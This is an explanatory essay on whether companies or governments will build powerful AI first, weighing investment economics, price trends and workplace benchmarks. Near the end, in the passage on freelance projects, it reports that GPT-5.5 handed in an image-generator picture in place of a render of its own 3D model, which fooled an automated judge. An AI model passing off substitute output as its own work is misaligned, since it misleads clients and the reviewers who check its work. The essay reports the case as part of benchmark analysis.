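# Will companies build powerful AI before governments or lone developers do?

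## What is the argument that companies will build powerful AI first?

Powerful AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work of skilled people, or more. The older literature mostly calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it is about as capable as people across the whole range of mental work, and superintelligence if it surpasses them. The difference seldom matters to the question of who will build it. A company might build it first (the company route), or a state body such as an intelligence agency or a national laboratory (the government route), or an individual or very small team (the lone-developer route). One long-standing argument is that companies will be first because better AI makes money, so they will pay to develop it, while governments are slow and individuals lack the means. Its proponents add that the pursuit of profit will bring powerful AI sooner.

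A developer's means matter because current AI is expensive to make. A developer trains a model by running calculations over huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little each time, until its answers improve. The total amount of calculation is called training compute, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^21 in a hundred days of running nonstop, and ten thousand such chips would perform 8.6 × 10^25. The developer has to buy or rent the chips and pay for electricity and skilled staff. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so a developer who wants to stay at the frontier has to pay again for every generation.

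Real contenders do not fit neatly into the three routes. Koetsier, in *AGI*, an interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, lists China's alliance of state and corporations, the American technology giants, government laboratories, and coalitions of open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use and change. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a deliberate mixture, in which one or more corporations with shareholders around the world would develop AGI inside a framework that a government defines, possibly as a public-private partnership. Universities have no route of their own, although the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes AI as largely an academic problem, driven by curiosity, until about 2020.

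### Five premises and two conclusions

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Better AI raises profits in ordinary business uses.
2. The maker of the AI keeps enough of the gain to make the work worth paying for.
3. That income, or the prospect of it, buys more compute and more staff, and these produce better AI.
4. Governments decide and hire more slowly than companies do.
5. Individuals cannot pay for the compute and the staff.

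Proponents conclude from these premises that a company will build powerful AI first, and that the profit motive will make it arrive sooner.

Running a firm, trading on financial markets and planning taxes can all serve as examples for the first premise. The closest early statement is Edge's essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, which covers the first two but comes no closer to tax planning than accounting. It argues that the first superhuman machines will be so expensive to build and power that they will have to earn money to survive, as trading machines at investment banks already do. It predicts that as computers advance beyond investing and accounting, company boards, which are used to delegating, will leave them more and more corporate decisions, including strategy. ToughSF's *An artificially managed society* (2016) also found the progress of AI clearest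 in finance and business, citing investment portfolios managed entirely by algorithms.

Competition is part of the argument that companies will build powerful AI first. In July 2009, on the blog that also carried his *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient* (2009), Tim Tyler argued that once robots are well developed, a company that is 99% robots will probably be the most profitable kind, and its rivals will follow. *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008) argues that people will want AI so that they can beat rival companies, politicians, research groups and nations. Because this rivalry pushes states as well as firms to develop AI, it does not by itself favour companies.

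It also matters whether the intermediate steps make money. If a firm could sell only the finished powerful AI, it might have to fund decades of work without revenue. Berglas had noticed that there was little practical need for computers with common sense, since people already have it, but he expected real demand for "incrementally more intelligent systems" once robots worked outside the factory. His later book, *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* (2015), builds on this expectation. According to the publisher's description, intelligent machines will arrive as a succession of increasingly intelligent software tools that people use in the real world. Sales of each tool could then help fund the next.

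The words "or the prospect of it" matter in the third premise because a company can evidently raise money for years on the belief that profits will come. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI had no business model before it released the image generator DALL-E and the chatbot ChatGPT. Its leaders believed that AGI itself would solve the problem and that profits would follow. The premise can therefore hold through a long run of losses, but only while investors expect profits later.

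Hiring is one piece of evidence for the fourth premise. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) criticises a proposal for publicly run AI that, as he reads it, rests on the assumption that a government could recruit leading experts simply by paying more. He considers the workforce the biggest hurdle, because people whose skills are useful in both sectors have reasons besides salary to prefer industry. This is one commentator's judgement, and it covers only hiring. A government that hires badly might still make decisions quickly or contract the work out.

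The fifth premise depends on whether powerful AI will take a few large leaps or many small steps, which Tyler asked in *The number of insights before superintelligence*. If a single theoretical breakthrough were enough, it could come at almost any time, and a clever outsider might make it. Tyler compared the problem with powered flight, where a few basic principles led to a long and complex engineering project, and with speech recognition, where weak hardware did not fully explain the slow progress. He could not rule out a "magic bullet", and thought the best candidate was a discovery about how large numbers of simple brain cells produce intelligence, but he saw little support for the idea in the history of the field. He expected a large organisation with a large research budget to do the work, and suggested that people trying in their basements and garages look into getting hired. Berglas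 disagreed, and thought that near the end a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish the work.

The two conclusions depend on different premises in this list. The claim that companies will be first compares actors, so it needs premises 4 and 5, and enough of the first three to give companies the means. It does not require profit to speed up progress. Suppose that commercial pressure drew researchers into lucrative dead ends, while governments and individuals did little. A company might still be first, but later than a patient academic programme would have been. The claim also needs a premise missing from the list, that governments let the companies carry on, because a state that is slow to build AI can still forbid the work or take it over.

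The conclusion that powerful AI will come sooner needs premises 1 to 3 but not the other two. Commercial work might make chips cheaper and methods better known for twenty years before a state laboratory takes the last step. The profit motive would then have brought the date forward, even though no company built powerful AI first. But this conclusion also rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the money is additional, meaning that nobody would otherwise have spent as much on the same research. The second, which Tyler had doubts about, is that the work customers pay for helps lead to powerful AI.

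### Tyler's driving problem

Two undated essays by Tyler make the fullest early case that companies will build powerful AI first. They probably date from the late 2000s, because one cites earnings from 2007 and his dated talks on related subjects are from the summer of 2009.

In *Superintelligence*, Tyler defines a "driving problem" as one that people use to foster the development of a desirable innovation. Solving that problem need not become the innovation's main use. In his examples, nuclear power came out of the effort to build the bomb, the ancient Greeks developed water power to grind grain, and hot air balloons began as a means of military communication. Some discoveries, such as penicillin and saccharin, had no driving problem and came about largely by chance. Tyler followed three clues to find the driving problem that would lead to superintelligence.

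He first argued that the research would probably be expensive. He also estimated that researchers with supercomputers would get the necessary hardware about ten years before those with desktop machines. Both points suggested that governments or large companies would build powerful AI first. Among government bodies, he singled out intelligence agencies such as the American National Security Agency (NSA), which had the computers, very able staff and extremely hard problems to solve. Among companies, he picked search firms, which had an obvious use for intelligent machines, and investment managers who traded on the stock market.

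His next clue was the length of the build-and-test cycle. Developers improve a machine by repeatedly building and testing it, so a good driving problem lets them repeat that cycle quickly. Mechanical sensors and limbs in the physical world are slow. A program that acts over the internet is faster, but limited by network speed. A self-contained artificial world such as the board game Go is fastest, because a computer can play against itself as fast as the hardware allows. Tyler thought Go was rich enough to demand deep intelligence.

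His last clue was what he called the core problem, getting machines to design machines. He held that no machine would count as superintelligent until it was better than people at designing machines, and that progress would speed up once machines did most of that work. On this view, Go and the stock market are mostly distractions, and perhaps developers should work on machine design directly. He compared this to designing high-level programming languages, where the task is to turn a description of what is wanted into the circuitry or machine code that does it.

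Tyler admitted that the clues conflict. Playing the stock market can make money, and a Go program will sell for something, but in his experience tools that turn descriptions into programs were extremely hard to sell. The most lucrative paths seemed to him to lead least directly to the goal. This is a problem for the claim that profit brings powerful AI sooner, because the money may go to work that does little to advance it. Tyler's answer was that financial considerations would strongly influence where the first superintelligence came from, while the other two clues would influence how its makers went about the work.

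He thought little more could be said with certainty, but he ranked search firms as the most likely to build powerful AI first, followed by stock market traders and then perhaps conglomerates, the global companies with interests in many markets. He rated governments lower. He found it hard to imagine the NSA's budget proposal for a superintelligent agent, and he thought the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were half-hearted. These are impressions, because outsiders can know little about secret programmes. He had better evidence in the history of the computer industry, where by his account companies had done most of the development and governments had contributed mainly by funding academic research.

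The companion essay, *The Awakening Marketplace*, asks whether the first synthetic intelligence will be the product of a company, a government or a lonely genius. Tyler describes a "super librarian" that grows out of a search company, a "super security" system in a secret government facility and a "super trader" that emerges from the stock market. He wrote the essay to draw attention to the trader. Allocating money well requires a broad understanding of the world, competition is constant, and machines can replace human traders gradually, starting with the easier problems. The funding also looked secure. Tyler cites James Simons, a financier who earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by using computers to trade.

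Tyler also considered a "super programmer" but set it aside. Self-improving machines would need great skill in software engineering, but he was inclined to treat that skill as a detail of implementation, because programs still have to do something for somebody. Writing code has since become the best-selling use of AI, which counts against his view. It also weakens the conflict he saw between his clues, because the work that pays is now much closer to machines designing machines than he expected. OpenAI, which Merchant credits with leading the boom in generative AI, doesn't fit his ranking either, because it didn't begin as a search firm, a trader or a conglomerate.

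### Forecasts that pointed to the state

Other writers looked at similar facts and expected governments or armed forces to build powerful AI first. The Edge essay is the oddest case, because it sets out much of the commercial argument and then says that the first superintelligent machines probably won't be corporate and that governments will operate them. It offers almost no support for this prediction. It goes on to discuss how dangerous such machines would be in the hands of bodies that make their own laws, but that danger doesn't make the outcome more likely.

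Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, applied Tyler's first clue, which is to follow the money, and concluded that the first AGI would descend from either a military machine or an advertising algorithm. He reasoned that most investment in AI research had traditionally come, directly or indirectly, from military agencies such as DARPA, and that corporations that live on advertising were now investing massively as well. Following the money narrows the field to rich states and rich companies, but choosing between them requires figures for what each is spending on AI.

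Shulman and Armstrong made a more developed case for the state in a 2011 outline for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. It considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors and so greatly accelerate technical progress. They argued that this might greatly disturb the balance between leading powers, whereas drones and other automated weapons do not, because a state that lags slightly can still deter an attack with older arms. A crash programme, which they called an "AI Manhattan Project", might give one state such systems months or even years before its rivals. In that time it could pull so many technological generations ahead that it could safely disarm nuclear-armed opponents. States have had leads of this length in nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union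 had help from espionage and Britain had taken part in the American project.

If this is right, states have a motive that no expected profit can match. The argument for companies doesn't account for such motives, since its fourth premise concerns only how fast governments act. However, Shulman and Armstrong made their claim conditional on states taking the potential of AI seriously. They also wrote of strong incentives for states to "ensure government control" over the decisive systems, and a state can gain control of a system that a company has built. Their reasoning gives more support to the expectation that governments will want to control powerful AI than to the expectation that they will build it. A reader who commented on the outline asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, citing IBM's work on Blue Brain, a brain-simulation project.

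By 2017 the general press was starting to cover the question, mostly as a contest between countries. Axios consulted four experts on the geopolitics of AI for *The war to create the singularity*. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar expected the breakthrough to come from China. Moore put the chance of a breakthrough in any decade at about 5 percent, because he thought nothing then under way anywhere would lead to it. Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, named the United States, citing its universities and innovative private sector. He also expected private companies to be the ones to succeed, and if they did, he thought it "far from clear" that any government could regulate the result effectively.

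## When does it pay a company to build powerful AI?

The forecasts that favour companies assume that a company would profit from building powerful AI. Whether it would depends on five quantities. The project costs C, which the company pays whether or not it succeeds, and it has a chance p of succeeding. If it succeeds, the AI creates value for its users, in saved labour and better decisions, worth V dollars a year. The company keeps only part of that value as income, and this part is the captured share, s. It also keeps it only until rivals offer something as good, which takes L years. Success therefore brings in s × V × L, and the project pays on average if

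p × s × V × L > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.8, V is $200 billion, s is 10% and C is $10 billion. The expected income is 0.8 × 10% × $200 billion, or $16 billion, for each year of the lead. A one-year lead would therefore more than cover the cost, but a four-month lead would return only about $5.3 billion. The company breaks even at seven and a half months. The two cases differ only in how quickly rivals catch up.

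The test is crude because it treats income as steady during the lead and zero afterwards, although some customers would stay. It also doesn't discount later income, and it assumes the investor doesn't mind risk. In the test, s must be what remains after the company pays to run the AI for its customers.

### How much of the value the maker keeps

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that competitive markets underinvest in invention, partly because of risk. A company can't predict what its research will find, and it can't fully insure itself against failure, because such insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. The best remedy he saw within private enterprise was a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Powerful AI is a large project for any company, so a cautious one will want the left side of the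 test to exceed C by a good margin.

Information is also hard to own. A company that uses a discovery in a product reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Selling the discovery is hard because buyers can't judge its worth without learning it, and once they have learned it they have no need to pay. Selling access to an AI model over the internet eases the problem, since customers get the model's answers without getting the model itself, but the methods behind the model can still leak. Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for other research.

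Part of Arrow's argument holds even if nobody copies the invention. Suppose a task costs $100 when people do it, and an invention lowers the cost to $90. The inventor can then charge a $10 royalty, keep the price at $100 and collect the whole gain. If the invention lowers the cost to $1, the inventor may earn most by setting the price at, say, $40 and selling far more. Customers then keep $60 of the saving on every task. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions, and powerful AI would be a major invention.

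He also showed that a protected monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer. Suppose a search firm earns $50 billion a year from a business that nobody else can enter, and AI would replace it with one that earns $70 billion. The firm would gain only $20 billion a year by building AI, while a newcomer would gain all $70 billion. This counts against Tyler's ranking of search firms as the most likely builders, but only while those firms feel safe from newcomers. Once a newcomer threatens to take the $50 billion anyway, the firm can no longer protect that income by choosing not to build AI.

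The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. In a 2005 revision with estimates for major American industries, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, he again found that firms keep only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advances.

Nordhaus's 2% is not directly comparable with s in the test, because it is a share of social returns, which include the value that users enjoy long after rivals have copied the innovation. If an AI creates $200 billion a year for five years, and its maker keeps 10% in the first year and nothing later, the maker gets $20 billion out of $1 trillion, or 2%. The illustrative 10% is therefore compatible with his estimate. But if the maker kept only 2% even during its lead, it would need a lead of just over three years to recover its $10 billion.

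The share for current AI may be nearer the low end. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on tasks a frontier model completes half the time, using the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost. If customers pay close to that, the maker takes in about $3, before expenses, for work that a person would charge $100 to do, and the customer keeps most of the rest. The customer's real saving is smaller, because half the attempts fail and somebody has to check them. Even so, a company without close rivals could charge a lot more.

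AI companies could also try to keep more of the value their AI creates by using it themselves. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* proposes that they set up their own businesses and run them on their models. They would then receive what those businesses earn, instead of what outside customers agree to pay for access.

### How fast the price of a capability falls

A company that was still the only one with a capability would have little need to cut its prices, so prices give an indication of how long a lead lasts. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

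A task can cost more even when tokens get cheaper, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens quadruples, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a benchmark of hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Prices therefore fell fastest for the newest abilities, which a company would most like to charge for.

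Later estimates are further apart. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall at thirteenfold a year, based on the cost of completing tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimated a much slower fall in the price per token, about 40% a year for a given level of capability between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu related thousands of posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Other reasonable treatments of the same data gave between 29% and 59%. His main index did not fall from January to July 2026. He could not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

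As Zhu points out, that last result doesn't refute the thirteenfold estimate. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months, and his series covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch data. Also, most of the fast estimates follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, while Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including models that are poor value. The cheapest adequate product matters more for the investment test, because a single rival who sells one can take the customers.

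Zhu's data do support one simplification in the test. L roughly describes income that holds up for a while and then falls sharply. The posted price of an existing model barely changed from month to month, and the price of capability dropped in steps when new models entered the market. However, some of those new models came from the leader itself. OpenAI's small models GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano account for much of two of the three largest drops, so a company may end its own lead before a rival does.

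Not every price cut reduces profit, because better algorithms lower a company's costs as well as its prices. Gundlach and colleagues separated technical progress from competition by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition already keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall in prices each year to better algorithms, more than they attributed to competition. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that investors also pay part of the cost of AI, and predicts that AI companies will need wider margins once they sell shares to the public.

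### If rivals copy too soon

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025, is close to a real example of the four-month lead. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products in that time and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve its users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, which is the left side of the test. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release, which is C. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed some ten months to repay that cost. Salaries, marketing and administration also used up the $2 billion, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

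These are outsiders' estimates from press reports, and the choice of which research to count as a cost of GPT-5 is partly arbitrary. Counting research from a longer period would make the loss larger. But the research also helps OpenAI build later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates what that model cost.

This second point is the main reply to the objection. Companies invest in a series of models, and Sevilla and colleagues note that even an unprofitable model attracts customers and helps to raise money for the next one, which may earn far more. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example with invented figures from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. A model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024, but the company also spends $1 billion that year training its successor, so it loses $800 million. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company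 spends $10 billion on the next model and loses $8 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's losses grow every year because the next model costs ten times as much.

If the estimate is roughly right, GPT-5 did not earn back twice what was spent on it. Its developer then depends on a later generation that earns much more or keeps its lead for longer. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. A company might have more computing power or a secret method, customers might find it harder to leave a model that keeps learning from its work with them, or each company might settle into its own niche. Open-weight models make a lead harder to keep, since Gundlach and colleagues put them only a few months to a year behind the frontier. But fast copying need not stop a company whose investors are patient. Sevilla and colleagues point to Uber, which accumulated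 losses of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

### If narrow tools earn enough

A company might profit from AI that is much less powerful and see no reason to go further. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, an essay written when a billion-parameter model still counted as sophisticated, makes this case. Most companies that use machine learning choose the simplest model that does the job. Making a model larger brings diminishing returns. Engineers can write tests for a tool with a few uses, but it's unclear how they would test a system that is supposed to do anything. A firm could also spend the money on hiring people for planning and buying machines for the tasks that machines do better.

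The investment test applies most directly to the last consideration. Suppose a narrow tool costs $1 billion, has a 95% chance of working, creates $20 billion of value a year and keeps its lead for two years. If the company captures 10% of that value, its expected income is $3.8 billion, or 3.8 times the cost. The powerful AI in the first example returns 1.6 times its cost over a one-year lead. A firm with only a few billion dollars should therefore build the narrow tool. But the powerful AI has an expected profit of $6 billion, against $2.8 billion for the tool, so a firm with plenty of money would want to build both.

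Companies could build powerful AI first even if most of them didn't want to, because a few with enough money would suffice. The essay itself accepts that a small number of technology companies have the means and the motive. It also mentions that software markets tend to reward the best product far out of proportion to its advantage. If so, a small gain in performance could be worth a great deal even after returns to size have diminished. The market in late 2025 fits this argument fairly well. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on hard science questions, open-weight models were mostly the best value at low and middling cost, while closed models mostly had the top scores. A company that stopped at good-enough tools would be competing with open-weight models that anyone can run.

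The need for testing has limited sales less than the essay supposed, since companies have sold general chatbots since 2022 without testing them for every use. Opportunity cost remains an objection for any firm that has to choose. That objection would become stronger if the value of generality grew more slowly than its price, which is rising quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rises three- to eighteenfold a year.

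### If success destroys the value of money

Powerful AI might change the world so much that the income in the test would be worthless. *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a 2012 paper by the economist James Miller, considers a firm that could earn trillions for its investors by creating AGI. But the AGI might also make money worthless, for instance by abolishing scarcity or exterminating humanity. It seems that this prospect would put investors off.

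Miller argued that it would do the reverse. If money loses its value, every investment does equally badly, so a selfish investor can ignore those outcomes and compare investments only across the outcomes in which money still matters. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of making its investors rich and an 80% chance of ordinary failure. If success brings in $20 billion, as in the example with a one-year lead, the project returns $4 billion on average, less than its $10 billion cost. Now suppose 70 of those 80 percentage points become outcomes that destroy the value of money. Money still matters in the remaining 30% of cases, and the investors get rich in two thirds of them. Counting only those cases, the average return is about $13.3 billion, which exceeds the cost even though the project is no more likely to succeed than before and is far more dangerous.

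In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser asked Miller why investors would fund something that might destroy everything when they could refuse. Miller replied that one investor's refusal changes almost nothing. Somebody else will probably supply the money, and if this company doesn't attempt AGI, another will, or a state will for military reasons. Since investors face the danger either way, he argued, they may as well share in the gains. In his chapter, Miller added that such a firm might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for safe AGI.

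Miller's argument compares investments only with one another, but somebody who expected money to become worthless soon could also spend it now. Robin Hanson, an economist who replied to the chapter in the same volume, accepted the logic but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagined one firm developing the entire system at once and remaking the world overnight, whereas Hanson expected an industry in which each firm improves a small part. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson also disputed that an AI of human ability could become more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks. Miller granted that the history of technology supports Hanson, and that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks such a rapid gain in power sufficiently unlikely.

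Hanson also thought that an ambitious and risky AI project was more likely in a private company than in a publicly traded one. Most private companies have a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider outcomes in which money loses its value. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in March 2026, when Axios described them as widely expected to go public, so Miller's case may become more relevant to them if they do. But in both Hanson's and Miller's views, the possibility that money loses its value gives companies little reason not to build powerful AI.

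### When a government does the sum

A government can apply the same test without the captured share, because it gains from cheaper medicine or better public services even if nobody pays the maker for them. If the users are its own citizens, it can count all of V. In the original example, this raises the expected benefit from $16 billion to $160 billion a year, and the project repays its $10 billion in about 23 days. The benefit also continues after other countries have matched the AI. A military lead over rival states, the motive that Shulman and Armstrong stressed, would add to the benefit.

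A government should also weigh the harm powerful AI could do. Miller's investor can disregard a catastrophe because his own money barely affects whether it happens, but a state that can forbid or delay a project has much more influence. A government that took the danger seriously might decide not to build powerful AI, however large the benefits. It would gain less by abstaining if it expected another state to go ahead anyway.

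A government may also want powerful AI to exist without having a reason to build it. If a company can expect a one-year lead, it will pay for the work itself, and the public will receive 90% of the value without the government spending anything. The case for public money is strongest when the lead is only four months, because the project is then not worth funding for the company, although it would be hugely valuable to the country. Arrow drew this conclusion about research in general. He thought that the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance part of it, and noted that most basic research already took place outside industry.

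A state that pays for research may still get poor results. Arrow cited an argument by his colleague Charles Hitch that governments are biased against risky research and centralise it too much. In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, Hitch compared two ways of buying military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, the Army Air Corps flew them against each other, and the winner got the production contract. Later, when a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, no company could take that risk, so the Air Force chose a company based on its drawings and covered that company's costs. Companies had a strong incentive to promise too much at the design stage, and the winner no longer faced a competitor.

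A government's return from building powerful AI may be ten times as large as a company's, so we can't conclude from returns alone that companies will build it before governments do. To build it first, a company has to expect to earn enough to cover its costs, and it has to be better than the state at deciding, hiring and building.

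## How much is AI that helps run a company worth?

In the investment test, V is the value that an AI creates for its users each year. For an AI that helps run companies, wages are a natural way to estimate V, because a firm has no reason to pay more for a machine than for people who do the same work equally well. How well this works depends on whether the AI does the tasks of ordinary staff, coordinates their work or makes management decisions.

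Wages limit how much AI is worth for staff tasks, but the limit is high. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 American occupations in which people work mostly at computers. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, so the $200 billion a year in the earlier example is less than 7% of their pay.

Coordination means dividing up work, checking it and keeping people from waiting for one another. Suppose a manager earns $150,000 and coordinates ten people who earn $80,000 each. An AI that coordinated them equally well would save the firm $150,000. If it also gave each of the ten people 10% more useful working time, that would be worth another $80,000. A better coordinator is therefore worth more than the manager's wage.

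Wages are an even poorer guide to the value of decisions. Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million a year at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. An AI that matched her judgement would save the company $10 million a year, but one whose decisions raised profit by half a percent of revenue would be worth $100 million a year. Much of what powerful AI could earn beyond what a useful assistant earns probably depends on its making better decisions than the people it replaces. Bad decisions can cost just as much, so a company would want strong evidence before letting an AI decide.

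### Staff tasks

Most of the evidence concerns staff tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience build 1,320 tasks from their own work. A task took an expert about seven hours on average, and the work produced included spreadsheets, slide decks and technical drawings. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the work of the best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a later model.

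Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists a rating of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July 2026, and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol's work would win about four in five comparisons with GPT-5.5's. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, about 45 points below Sol and observed that it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

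A high score doesn't translate directly into savings, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of having an expert try the model once, review the result and redo the task if the result isn't good enough. If M is the price of using the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of having a person do the task and w the share of attempts that are good enough, the expected cost is

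M + R + (1 − w) × H.

At median wages, paying a person to do a task (H) cost $361 on average, and paying one to review the model's output (R) cost $86. GPT-5 cost 474 times less than a person, or about 76 cents a task, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. If a firm tries GPT-5 first and has a person redo the tasks it fails, the expected cost is about $307 a task, a saving of 15%. OpenAI received 76 cents for work that was worth about $55 to the customer, so it captured between 1% and 2% of the value, even before the cost of running the model.

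If w rises to GPT-5.5's 84.9% and the other costs stay the same, the expected cost falls to about $141, most of it for review. Eliminating the remaining failures would save another $55 a task, but eliminating the need for review would save $86, so a firm in this position would pay more for work it didn't have to check than for a perfect score on the test.

A firm might already be tempted to skip the review. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is just under 2% of all its results. If these mistakes cost the firm an average of about $4,700 each, they would cancel the $86 it saved on an average task by not checking. However, this calculation is somewhat unfair to AI because it leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing people's work.

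### Whole projects

Models do far worse on complete freelance jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects from experienced Upwork freelancers in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

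When the index began, the best AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps by itself, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In less than a year the record rose to 15.8%, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3%, although its work matched or beat a professional's on 84.9% of GDPval tasks.

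Part of this gap arises because many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, animation or sound, which agents need specialised software to produce. In an analysis of failed projects, 45.6% had work of amateur quality and 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, such as a truncated video. An accountant doesn't need 3D models or animation, and so could get much more from GPT-5.5 than you would expect from the 6.3% figure.

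GDPval also removes some of the difficulty of a real job. The instructions explain the whole task, and the model delivers its work once. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with instructions cut to 42% of their original length. It did worse when it had to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem, which employees have to do all the time.

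Errors can also accumulate over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete twenty steps without error only about 36% of the time. In line with this, models in GDPval did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the freelance projects that took people longer. Length may matter less there than whether the model has the skills a project requires.

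Test results depend on the set-up as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis used its own implementation of the test and measured 69% for Astra and 60% for Sol. A firm deciding what to pay for the model would learn little from either set of scores until it had tried the model on its own workflows.

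The low automation rate also makes each acceptable project expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, plus the cost of paying someone to check which ones were acceptable. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the real figure is lower, but a client who could hire a freelancer for $200 might still prefer the freelancer.

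AI can't yet take over the checking either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It worked on the older models used to calibrate it, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which agents are still bad at. A second agent that criticised drafts improved the results, so AI can already help with checking, though it can't yet replace the person who signs off.

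### Running a shop

Experiments in which AI runs a small shop test coordination and decisions together. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

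Anthropic still thought AI middle managers might be close, because better tools and instructions could fix many of these errors. It also pointed out that an AI manager doesn't need to be perfect, and in some cases only has to compete with human performance at a lower cost.

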